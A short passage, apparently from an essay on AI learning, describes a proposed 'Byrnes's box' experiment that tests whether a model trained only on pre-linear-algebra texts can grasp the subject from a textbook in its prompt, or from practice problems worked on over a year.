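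A smaller version of Byrnes's box could test this. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before linear algebra existed, give it a modern textbook in its prompt and ask difficult questions. Byrnes predicts the model would fail, because the concepts would be missing from its weights. A harder version would leave out the textbook and give many copies of the model practical problems, a way to check their answers and a year to work.
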